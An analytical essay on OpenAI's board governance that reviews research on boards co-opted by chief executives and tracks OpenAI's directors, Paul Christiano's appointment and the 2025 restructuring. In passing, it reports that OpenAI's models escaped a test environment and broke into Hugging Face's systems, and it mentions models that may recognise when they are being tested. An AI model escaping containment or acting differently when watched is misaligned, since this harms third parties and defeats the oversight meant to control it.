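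Adams and colleagues discuss a related model by Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez (2003), in which a chief executive can do something that helps the company but is hard on her personally. She won't do it if a strong board can later use the threat of dismissal to take away her reward, so a weaker board that keeps her on can get more effort from her. Under a mission board, that effort might include slowing down a profitable product. A chief executive is more likely to risk that if she feels secure in her job, but the same security also protects a chief executive who rushes the product out.

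One possible remedy is to give the two jobs to different people, as in countries where companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* compares single and dual boards with this tension in mind. With a dual board, the chief executive could discuss strategy with her advisers without giving the same information to the people who decide whether to dismiss her. The supervisors would still need another way to learn about safety problems.

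Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect managers' wrongdoing directly, and think that at best it relies on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press to uncover it. At an AI company, outside testers and staff who report straight to the directors could provide similar information. An independent board needs these sources more than a friendly one does, because the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it.

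## Studies of boards chosen under executive influence

The bargaining model predicts that a successful chief executive will get a friendlier board. Economists have tested this mostly on large listed American companies, which must publish their directors' names, executives' pay and other details that a charity or private firm can withhold.

### Who proposes new directors

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, asked whether companies appoint different people when the chief executive helps to choose them. They counted a chief executive as involved if he sat on the nominating committee (the directors who pick candidates) or if the company had no such committee. Their sample consisted of 766 outside directors whose appointments Fortune 500 companies, excluding financial firms and electric utilities, announced between 1994 and 1996 (Yermack,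 2002, *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*).

They classed these outsiders as "independent" or "grey". A grey director doesn't work for the company but has a conflict of interest, such as a consulting contract, a family tie to a top manager or an employer that does significant business with the company. Companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors appointed more grey directors and fewer independent ones.

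Share prices also reacted less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. These directors had passed the usual test of independence, so investors apparently saw a difference that the test did not measure. An earlier version of the paper, Shivdasani and Yermack (1998), reports that these directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, so investors may have worried that they would be too busy to do the job well, rather than too loyal to the chief executive.

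Chief executives have since lost most of their formal role in choosing directors. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ proposed rules requiring nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that the share of companies whose chief executive was involved, by Shivdasani and Yermack's definition, fell from about 54 per cent in 1998 to 1.9 per cent in 2010.

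Chief executives still suggest some new directors. Since 2003 American listed companies have had to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, looked for this information on 20,746 directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, and found it for only 27 per cent. Among those, search firms had recommended 42 per cent, sitting independent directors 29 per cent, the chief executive 15 per cent and other executives 5 per cent. The true figure for chief executives is probably higher, because companies have a reason not to disclose such recommendations. Search firms may also look among people the board already knows. Of their candidates, 26 per cent had a direct connection to the board, and in 70 per cent of those cases it was to the chief executive.

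A chief executive might recommend people because he knows better candidates than the directors do, or because he expects those people to be loyal. Ferri and colleagues found more evidence for the second explanation. The chief executive's candidates had no better executive experience than the independent directors' candidates and less board experience, and share prices did not react more favourably to them. They were more common at companies where the chief executive was powerful, for example because he also chaired the board. Shareholders later opposed them more often at re-election, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these directors sided with management. That evidence is indirect, since some shareholders may have voted against them because they knew who had recommended them.

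Ferri and colleagues could compare only the candidates who got seats. The messages between Altman and Microsoft in November 2023 are unusual because they also include the names of people who did not get seats.

### Counting co-opted directors

Coles and colleagues used a measure that needs only dates. They call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office, and define:

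co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ total number of directors

Co-option runs from 0 to 1. If five of nine directors joined after the chief executive took office, it is 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56. A second version weights each director by years on the board, on the theory that long-serving directors have more influence. If the five newcomers have served two years each and the other four have served ten years each, the weighted figure is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2.

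The study covers companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1996 to 2010. The average board had nearly ten members, 69 per cent of them independent, and co-option of 0.47. About half of the independent directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. Co-option kept rising over a chief executive's time in office while the independent share of the board hardly changed, so an outsider who checked only for independence would have missed the rise.

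The table gives the main results. The standard deviation of co-option, a typical difference between companies, is 0.32, or about three seats on a board of ten.

| Outcome | One standard deviation more co-option | More independent directors of any kind | More independent directors who predate the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | About two-thirds weaker | No clear difference | Stronger |
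| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, about $345,000 a year | No clear difference, or slightly higher | Lower |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, but this could be chance | Weaker | Stronger |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | 3% higher | Slightly lower | Lower |

Coles and colleagues estimated that if a company's shares did 10 percentage points worse against the market, the chief executive's chance of being forced out rose by about 13 per cent on a board with average co-option, 5 per cent on a board one standard deviation above average, and 1 per cent on a fully co-opted board. These are relative increases in a small probability, since forced departures happened in only 2.5 per cent of company-years. They also defined "forced" crudely, as any departure before the age of 60, which would include a 55-year-old who quit for a better job and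 miss a 62-year-old whom the board fired.

The study found a weaker link between dismissal and bad results when boards were more co-opted, but it does not show that such boards dismiss fewer people. In its main regression, higher co-option went with more departures before 60 at any plausible level of share performance. Some of this is probably arithmetic, because co-option rises while a chief executive is in office and drops when a successor arrives, so it tends to be high in the year someone leaves. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, does cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which co-opted directors made dismissal less likely.

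Coles and colleagues also tested the older measure, whether the chief executive had a formal part in nominations. They found no detectable relation between it and pay, or between it and the link from performance to dismissal. Taking the chief executive off the nominating committee may do little if most of the directors joined during his tenure.

### Ties from outside the boardroom

A director can also have known the chief executive for years before joining the board. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, searched the biographies of 20,189 directors at 2,083 S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2007. They counted four kinds of tie between a director and the chief executive:

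- they currently served together at another company;
- they had both worked for the same other company in the past;
- they had attended the same school and graduated within a year of each other;
- they were both active in the same club, charity or other organisation, such as the Boy Scouts of America or the Chicago Symphony Orchestra.

About 16 per cent of directors, counting each director once a year, had at least one tie to their chief executive. The share was much higher on some boards, such as that of the bank Citi in 2001, where 56 per cent of directors had a tie to the chief executive, Sandy Weill.

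About 69 per cent of the directors with ties still counted as independent. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint people with ties, as the bargaining model predicts. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by company rules that protect managers from shareholders. A one-standard-deviation increase in power was associated with 18 per cent more ties among new directors.

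In the same data, companies with more independent directors were not reliably worth more. But when Fracassi and Tate stopped counting directors with ties to the chief executive as independent, they found a modest positive relation. The official definition counts the chief executive's friends as independent, which may help explain why earlier research found so little benefit from independent directors.

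Companies with many ties also bought other companies more often, and their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids did. Acquisitions are a good test of board oversight because the chief executive usually proposes them and the board has to approve them.

### Success and friendly boards

Most of these comparisons share a weakness that economists call an identification problem. A chief executive who performs well may gain a friendly board and also deserve to keep the job, so friendly boards and job security can occur together even if the boards do nothing to protect the executive.

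Suppose a hundred companies each hire a chief executive, and half of the chief executives are good at the job. Each company has ten directors and replaces one a year without considering loyalty. The boards dismiss the poor chief executives after three years and keep the good ones for ten. Every board with co-option above 0.3, meaning that more than three of its ten directors joined under the current chief executive, then has a good chief executive and no reason to dismiss them. A researcher would find that highly co-opted boards never dismiss their chief executives, even though no director had acted out of loyalty.

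Directors' experience of a chief executive can also give them good reason to respond less to bad news. In the earlier numerical example, one weak year cut the directors' belief that a new chief executive was good from 0.5 to 0.2. After three strong years, that belief would be above 0.98, and a weak fourth year would lower it only to 0.94. Keeping her would be sensible, and by then four of the ten directors would count as co-opted.

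Coles and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between companies, and by taking out the part of co-option that length of service explains. The pay result barely changed, but the dismissal result became weaker, and in one version it was no longer statistically significant. The dismissal result held up better when they weighted directors by years on the board. Length of service on its own also weakened the link between performance and dismissal, but it did not raise pay. Directors learning to trust a good chief executive is therefore a less likely explanation for the pay result than for the dismissal result.

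Their best test uses another of the 2002 stock exchange rules, which required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding new directors. Directors who join after the chief executive count as co-opted, so the rule increased co-option for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The pay result remained strong in this test. The dismissal result pointed the same way, but with weaker evidence, and the investment result could have been due to chance.

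Other reforms, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, came at the same time. The researchers used companies that already met the majority rule to estimate the effect of those reforms and subtract it. This works only if the reforms affected those companies in the same way as companies that did not yet meet the rule.

Fracassi and Tate used deaths and retirements instead, since a director who dies or reaches the company's mandatory retirement age does not leave because of recent results. Of the 101 independent directors who died and the 866 who retired, 151 had a tie to the chief executive. After these 151 departures, the company's market value relative to its recorded assets rose about 7 per cent more than after the others.

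A board might lose useful experience when any director leaves, and comparing the two groups removes that effect. But the difference was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Only 17 of the 151 directors with ties had died, and a company can prepare for a retirement years ahead. The study is still better evidence than a simple comparison between friendly and unfriendly boards, because the timing of these departures did not depend on the chief executive's success.

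Ferri and colleagues make no causal claim, since a board chooses where to look for candidates according to what it wants. Similarly, Shivdasani and Yermack found a share-price change after the appointment, but companies that let their chief executives choose directors may have differed from the rest in other ways that investors cared about.

### Evidence in favour of co-opted boards

Some researchers have found benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more corporate innovation, mainly through co-opted independent directors. It suggests that managers take more worthwhile risks when they are less likely to be fired for a failed project. Like Coles and colleagues, it also found that pay and dismissal depended less on performance at companies with more of these directors. Researchers can therefore accept the same findings and still disagree about whether a chief executive's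 job security is good for the company.

Coles and colleagues had similarly found that higher co-option went with higher company value at firms that depended heavily on research or specialised skills, though these results were preliminary and they did not publish them in detail. OpenAI looks more like those firms than like an average member of the S&P 1500.

Recent work is less favourable to co-opted boards. Miah (2025), summarising research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies with such boards had more takeover defences, paid their managers more and performed worse. Good governance in other respects and more women among directors and managers reduced the harm. These findings don't strictly contradict the ones on innovation, since a company could produce more patents and still earn lower profits, but they lead to opposite advice about whom to appoint.

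A different challenge comes from Australia, where the stock exchange told companies to appoint a majority of directors with no links to management or large shareholders, or explain why they had not. Swan and Forsberg (2014) compared each company with itself over time and found that performance fell significantly when independent directors replaced "grey" directors, the non-executives who had such links. The grey directors had made better decisions about acquisitions and tied chief executives' pay more closely to performance.

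The Australian definition of independence explains part of the conflict with the American studies. A director who represents a large shareholder counts as grey rather than independent in Australia, but may have more reason than anyone to watch the chief executive. The Australian result is therefore stronger evidence against removing knowledgeable directors who have something at stake than for letting chief executives choose their own overseers.

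Friendly directors seem most useful as advisers. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* predicted a trade-off between advice and monitoring, and *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) cites several studies that found one. In those studies, ties between directors and chief executives improved the flow of information and the board's advice but weakened its monitoring.

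### Applying the results to a mission board

These studies all cover companies with shareholders, not charities. Their most directly applicable finding for a self-perpetuating board is that chief executives can influence appointments without a formal role in them. Listed companies must have independent nominating committees, but executives still recommended about a fifth of the new independent directors whose recommender was known. Altman had no vote on the directors who joined in November 2023, but he could still affect which candidates were acceptable.

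The co-option formula also works for a charity, because it needs no share price. However, it measures only when directors joined, which is a rough guide to the chief executive's influence over their selection. Summers would count as co-opted because he joined while Altman was chief executive, although D'Angelo probably suggested him. Such cases may average out across thousands of companies, but a single one can change the figure a lot on a board of three or seven.

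The outcomes in these studies are harder to apply to OpenAI. A listed company's directors can see that its shares have fallen behind the market, and a researcher can check whether they responded, but OpenAI's mission has no such daily measure. Innovation is also not always good for a mission board. Shareholders may be pleased if job security makes managers bolder, but a board in charge of AI safety may sometimes need managers to hold a product back.

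Company directors have money at stake too. In Yermack's sample, the median outside director owned about $21,000 of the company's shares on joining and $375,000 by the fifth annual report. Outside directors were more likely to keep their seats and gain seats on other boards when the company did well. A mission director with no shares lacks these reasons to replace a failing chief executive, but also has less to lose by stopping something profitable. The studies can't show which effect is larger, because nearly all company directors have the same kind of incentive.

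Shareholders are another check that a self-perpetuating board lacks. They can vote against a director or sell to a buyer who will replace the whole board. Fracassi and Tate found that the gain after a director with ties departed was concentrated in companies with weak shareholder rights. Friendly directors might therefore do more damage at a charity than in the average company. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between companies with strong and weak rights was not statistically significant.

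To study the same question in charities, researchers would need to know who first proposed each director, whether the chief executive voted on the appointment, and how that director later voted when the board and the chief executive disagreed. Few organisations publish these records.

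## Who has joined and left the board since 2024

OpenAI announces its new directors by name but seldom discloses who proposed them. As a private company, it does not have to.

In early December 2026 the nonprofit board had eleven members. In June, OpenAI's structure page listed eight of them. The OpenAI Foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September. No later change had become public.

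The table covers everyone who has served since March 2024. OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, has had its own board since October 2025. Most of the business ties listed come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. "None listed" means that these critics, who had reason to look for ties, named none.

| Director | Background | On the nonprofit board | On the board of OpenAI Group PBC | Reported business ties | Who proposed them |
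|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive | Until November 2023, and again since March 2024 | Yes | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | Not known |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Since 2018 | Yes | Quora's chat platform Poe is a major customer | Not known |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Since November 2023, as chair | Yes, as chair | Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models | Investors, staff and the old board all backed him |
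| Larry Summers | Economist, former Treasury secretary | November 2023 to November 2025 | For about three weeks | Advised firms on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley | Probably D'Angelo |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Since March 2024 | Yes | None listed | Nadella suggested her to Altman in November 2023 |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Since March 2024 | Yes | None listed | Not known |
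| Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of Instacart | March 2024 to 2025 | No | Became an OpenAI executive | Not known |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Since June 2024 | Yes | None listed | Not known |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Since August 2024 | Non-voting observer | None listed | Not known |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Since January 2025 | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | Not known |
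| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Since July 2026 | Yes | Nubank is a customer | Not known |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Since July 2026 | Yes | BNY is a customer | Not known |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Since September 2026 | Non-voting observer | Worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Not known |

The last column has the most detail on the directors whose names came up in November 2023, because Musk's lawsuit and the press made those negotiations public. There are no similar disclosures about the people who joined later.

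### From seven directors to eleven

The board had no specialist in AI safety in March 2024. OpenAI appointed one that August, nine months after Toner and McCauley left: Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon (OpenAI, 2024). Much of his research concerns robustness, which is how well an AI system withstands attempts to trick or break it. He now chairs the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. Nakasone and D'Angelo also sit on the committee, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

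Adebayo Ogunlesi joined the board in January 2025. He is a senior executive and director of BlackRock, which bought his infrastructure investment firm. OpenAI (2025) said it appointed him for his knowledge of infrastructure and finance.

OpenAI hired Simo from its board in 2025 to run its applications business. She gave up her seat and went from overseeing Altman to working for him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* that she became a part-time adviser in July 2026 after a chronic illness worsened. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected her conduct as a director. But tests of independence usually cover only a director's past and present jobs, so a director who hopes to work for the chief executive one day would pass them.

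Summers resigned in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a US House committee had released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, including an exchange about public attitudes to sexual harassment allegations. There is no sign that a disagreement about OpenAI played a part. His departure removed one of the two people who had led the review of Altman's firing and left the board with eight members until the following summer.

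OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince on 21 July 2026. On the same day it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The timing was probably a coincidence, since recruiting the head of a large bank tends to take months.

OpenAI's plan to go public better explains the choice. The company had filed confidentially in June, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the two men the sort of "Wall Street ballast" a company collects before it faces public investors. The OpenAI Foundation gave other reasons, including their philanthropy and their record of combining innovation with disciplined governance. Vince was once chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, so he knows how a large organisation keeps its risk-takers in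 check, although the risks there were financial.

### One director left from before Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023, Toner, who joined in 2021, was the only one of OpenAI's six directors who had joined after Altman became chief executive. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it listed Altman as chief executive and Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley among the other directors. Coles and colleagues measured co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which for OpenAI that morning was 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. By September 2026, every director except Altman and D'Angelo had joined under Altman, and co-option was 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. The average company in their sample had 0.47.

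| Date | Directors | Joined after Altman became chief executive | Co-option | Joined after Altman regained his board seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023, morning | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | – |
| December 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | – |
| March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 5 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 6 |

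The first row fits the research on companies, since a board with low co-option dismissed its chief executive. The research fits the individual directors much less well. Toner, the only co-opted director, voted to dismiss Altman, while Brockman, who was on the board before Altman became chief executive, resigned in protest.

The formula also fits a founder poorly. An executive hired from outside has no say in choosing the directors who hire him, but Altman could vote on several of those who hired him. He had helped lead the charity since 2015, so he was already a director when D'Angelo and McCauley joined in 2018.

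The count of co-opted directors overstates Altman's role in other cases. It includes Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman, but Altman was off the board and had no vote when the directors chose them. The last column of the table therefore counts only directors who joined after he regained his vote. The board had no such directors in March 2024. By July 2026 they made up half the board, and in September they became a majority.

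Christiano was the director who tipped that balance. He has publicly said that OpenAI is not on track to make its technology acceptably safe. None of Altman's votes on these six people is public.

When directors are weighted by years of service, the formula gives a little under 0.5. Much of the difference comes from Altman's long service, which counts in the total. Without him, the weighted figure is about 0.65, because D'Angelo accounts for roughly a third of the other ten directors' combined years of service.

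D'Angelo and Altman are the only current directors who were on the board when it fired Altman. The other directors have had to rely on colleagues, lawyers and the press to learn what the old board knew. If D'Angelo left, Altman would be the only director who could give a firsthand account of the firing.

### Directors whose companies deal with OpenAI

*Not For Private Gain* counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. They were six of the ten directors at the time and are six of the eleven now. All six also sit on the nine-member board of OpenAI Group PBC. The other three members of that board, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, have no reported ties of this kind.

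OpenAI's structure page described every director then serving as independent, except Altman. If Vélez and Vince also qualify, eight of the company's nine directors are independent, but the number falls to three if a commercial tie disqualifies a director. The critics accept that OpenAI passes under the narrow definition, which rules out only employees and managers. OpenAI has not published the test it applies, so outsiders cannot check how it treated each tie.

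Directors whose companies buy from OpenAI have mixed interests. As customers, they want low prices, which is bad for OpenAI's revenue. They also want better models soon, and a delay for safety could cost their companies money. The second interest is the greater worry for a board meant to protect OpenAI's mission. How much a director's company depends on OpenAI also matters. BNY and Nubank could keep operating as banks if OpenAI held back a model for six months, but Sierra and Poe are more dependent because they sell products built on such models.

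When Taylor launched Sierra in February 2024, he told Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, that he saw no inherent conflict with his role at OpenAI. His job there was governance, he said, and Sierra made customer-service products for businesses, not artificial general intelligence. He said Sierra bought from OpenAI "in addition to a number of others" and that he would step out of decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Robison pointed out that Reid Hoffman had left the board the year before to avoid the appearance of a similar conflict.

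Recusal would work well for a contract between Sierra and OpenAI. It is less useful for decisions about releasing models, because every release affects Sierra a little and the chair can hardly recuse himself from all of them. The overlap may also have grown. Taylor said in July 2026 that Vélez and Vince would be valuable "as OpenAI serves more businesses", and businesses are Sierra's customers too.

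D'Angelo's tie is older. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, considered Poe a significant conflict of interest as early as 2023, when D'Angelo seemed to be spending all his time on it. D'Angelo does not appear to have replied in public. His seat on the Safety and Security Committee makes the conflict more serious, because he helps decide whether to delay models that he may want to offer on Poe. But he already had Poe in November 2023, when he voted to dismiss the head of one of its main suppliers. That vote is evidence against the idea that a business tie makes a director obedient. A suspicious reader could attribute it to rivalry between Poe and ChatGPT, in which case the tie still mattered but made him more willing to dismiss the chief executive.

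OpenAI has replied only indirectly about Vélez and Vince. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed them, it praised both men's use of technology and did not mention that their companies were customers, although OpenAI profiles both companies on its website. In Ogunlesi's case, OpenAI treated the connection as a qualification. That is reasonable, because someone who finances data centres can tell the board whether a data-centre deal is good. He would also have an obvious reason to recuse himself if his own fund were the other party to the deal.

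Altman's investments are a similar problem on a larger scale. He holds no equity in OpenAI, so he does not profit directly when it does. But according to Inside Philanthropy, his fortune is invested in about 400 other companies, and he still has a conflict of interest when OpenAI buys from a company he partly owns.

Five of OpenAI's eleven directors have no listed commercial tie, so the company can find directors without one, though it could fairly object that excluding every customer would rule out many of the executives who understand large organisations. The difficulty is the proportion of directors with conflicts. A board can excuse one or two directors from a decision, but on a board of nine with six conflicted members, a decision that affected all six would leave three people to make it.

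### The appointment of Paul Christiano

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

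The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would have a seat on the Foundation's board only and would be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, likewise wrote that he was joining the nonprofit board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) mistakenly reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

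His government job is harder to establish because he has held more than one. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he designed and ran tests of the most advanced models. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). fnnews (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation, however, called him a current senior adviser at CAISI, which is itself part of the Commerce Department. Most likely, he stopped running the tests and stayed on as an adviser. He would take no part in government work on OpenAI, or in evaluating any company's models. In November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) listed only his former post as head of AI safety, so it is unclear whether he still advises the government.

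The recusal answers the most obvious objection, that an OpenAI director would help the government judge OpenAI or its rivals. But the government loses his help with the work he knew best, and he still knows whatever he learned about other companies' models before he joined. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, doubted that the recusal would calm fears about the industry's influence on policy. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether he had kept any equity from his years as an employee.

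### Why would the board choose a critic?

In his statement of 9 September, Christiano wrote that neither the AI industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and called the numbers a subjective belief. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

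OpenAI says it wanted this sort of director. The Foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate and wrote that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The Hugging Face incident had also given the directors good reason to want someone who could question engineers about it in detail. Christiano wrote that the rest of the board and the company's leaders were taking the risks seriously, and he would have had little reason to flatter them.

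The appointment also has less generous explanations. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware a second nonprofit-only director by late October, and Christiano filled that seat about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment was also good publicity in a bad week. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned the day before in protest at how companies were developing AI, and OpenAI was still under scrutiny for its agents' break-ins. OpenAI also gains from having a well-known critic on its board as it prepares to sell shares.

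OpenAI needed somebody because of the deadline, but that doesn't explain why it picked Christiano. Plenty of respectable professors would have met the requirement without telling the public that OpenAI was off track. Publicity is a better explanation, though OpenAI benefits from it only if he stays credible, which requires that he stay free to criticise the company.

Some of Christiano's peers feared that he would become less outspoken after joining the board. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". So far, Christiano has become more outspoken. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that he told an audience in Toronto on 10 November that for most of them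 "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". A week later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he wanted AI companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now". The 10% estimate was more than double the one he had given for "loss of control" two months earlier, though he may have meant something different by "takeover".

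Christiano's statements go much further than the paper for which Altman reprimanded Toner in 2023, but there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI has tried to remove him. The company may have become more tolerant of dissent. It may also have become more secure, since in 2023 Toner's vote could decide whether Altman kept his job, while Christiano is one of eleven directors.

This appointment doesn't fit the simple model of a self-perpetuating board, in which the majority always picks someone like-minded. Either OpenAI's majority is more worried about safety than its critics believe, or it judged that one dissenting vote would do it little harm. The next few vacancies would help show which explanation is right, because a majority that shared his worries would probably choose more people like him, and one that only wanted a critic for show would not.

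### What one seat can change

Christiano needs five other directors to form a majority on the full board. He would need only two other members on the Safety and Security Committee if the four people publicly known to sit on it, including him, are its only members. As an observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, he can hear the directors' discussions but cannot vote.

Christiano's expertise may count for more than his vote. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff. A committee like that depends on what the company's engineers tell it. If they reported that a new model had passed every test for deceptive behaviour, a general or a lawyer might ask whether the tests were thorough, while Christiano could ask whether the model had shown signs of recognising that it was being tested, and judge whether the answer made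 sense. Colleagues with doubts would also find it easier to voice them once someone of his standing had done so.

It is less clear whether Christiano could get the committee to do what he recommends in public. The committee oversees "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how broadly it interprets those words. They cover holding back a finished model, but might not cover stopping research on better algorithms before any dangerous model exists. If the committee refused to try to stop that research, confidentiality would probably prevent Christiano from telling anyone how the discussion went.

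Christiano could, however, resign and say publicly that OpenAI was ignoring serious risks. Regulators and investors would pay more attention to that than to a routine departure, especially around a share sale. Altman and the other directors know this, so he has some influence even when he is outvoted. But he can use it only once, and the remaining directors would then choose his successor.

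## Who appoints and removes directors since the 2025 restructuring

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can still choose their own successors. The October 2025 restructuring changed what those directors control, however, and put a second board between them and the chief executive.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company has shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. State attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where its charity is incorporated, not to block the change. Both agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice's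 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises that state's terms, which are nearly the same.

### Three links between the Foundation and the chief executive

Until October 2025 the nonprofit board managed the business directly and could dismiss its chief executive itself. There are now three steps:

1. The Foundation's directors choose who joins the Foundation's board.
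2. The Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC.
3. Those directors appoint the company's chief executive.

The second step depends on Class N stock, special shares in the company that only the Foundation holds. These shares give it power over the company's board, whereas an ordinary share is mainly a claim on profits. The Foundation also owns about 26 per cent of the ordinary shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion article by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026), points out that the two holdings are separate. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors. It would lose that power only by giving up the Class N stock, and under the California memorandum that decision belongs to the Foundation's own board.

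As a Foundation director, Altman can normally vote on who joins the Foundation's board and on whom the Foundation appoints to the company's board. He therefore helps choose the people who decide whether he keeps his job.

### The power to appoint and the power to remove

The California memorandum gives the Foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and "the power and authority", without the word "sole", to remove them. The Delaware summary has the same difference. OpenAI's structure page mentions only that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, so a reader could miss that somebody else can remove them too.

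Shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on today's board of nine.

A two-thirds vote is hard to reach while the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares. According to OpenAI, when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. If every share carries one vote and the rule means two-thirds of all shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 67 of the other holders' 74 percentage points, or about nine in ten of their votes. They could not reach that without Microsoft.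 Microsoft had no formal power over any OpenAI director in 2023, and its new power is only to help remove one.

The Foundation would then fill the empty seat. The memorandum does not mention vacancies separately, but a sole power to appoint should cover them, and none of its terms stops the Foundation from reappointing the same person. The two boards overlap, so a director who sits on both would keep their Foundation seat if shareholders removed them from the company's board, and could vote on who fills the vacancy.

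So shareholders can remove a particular director but cannot appoint a replacement. Removals could still change the balance of votes among the remaining directors while seats were empty. A director who expected to lose a well-paid or prestigious seat might become more cautious. And if shareholders removed three directors a year for several years, the Foundation might start appointing people it expected them to tolerate. Not For Private Gain argues that without the one-third limit, shareholders could cancel the Foundation's choices by immediately dismissing each new director.

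### Rules about who may sit on the company's board

The attorneys general required a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and one of the campaigners behind Not For Private Gain, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview, that this definition might give the attorneys general grounds to act if a director's indirect interests became too large.

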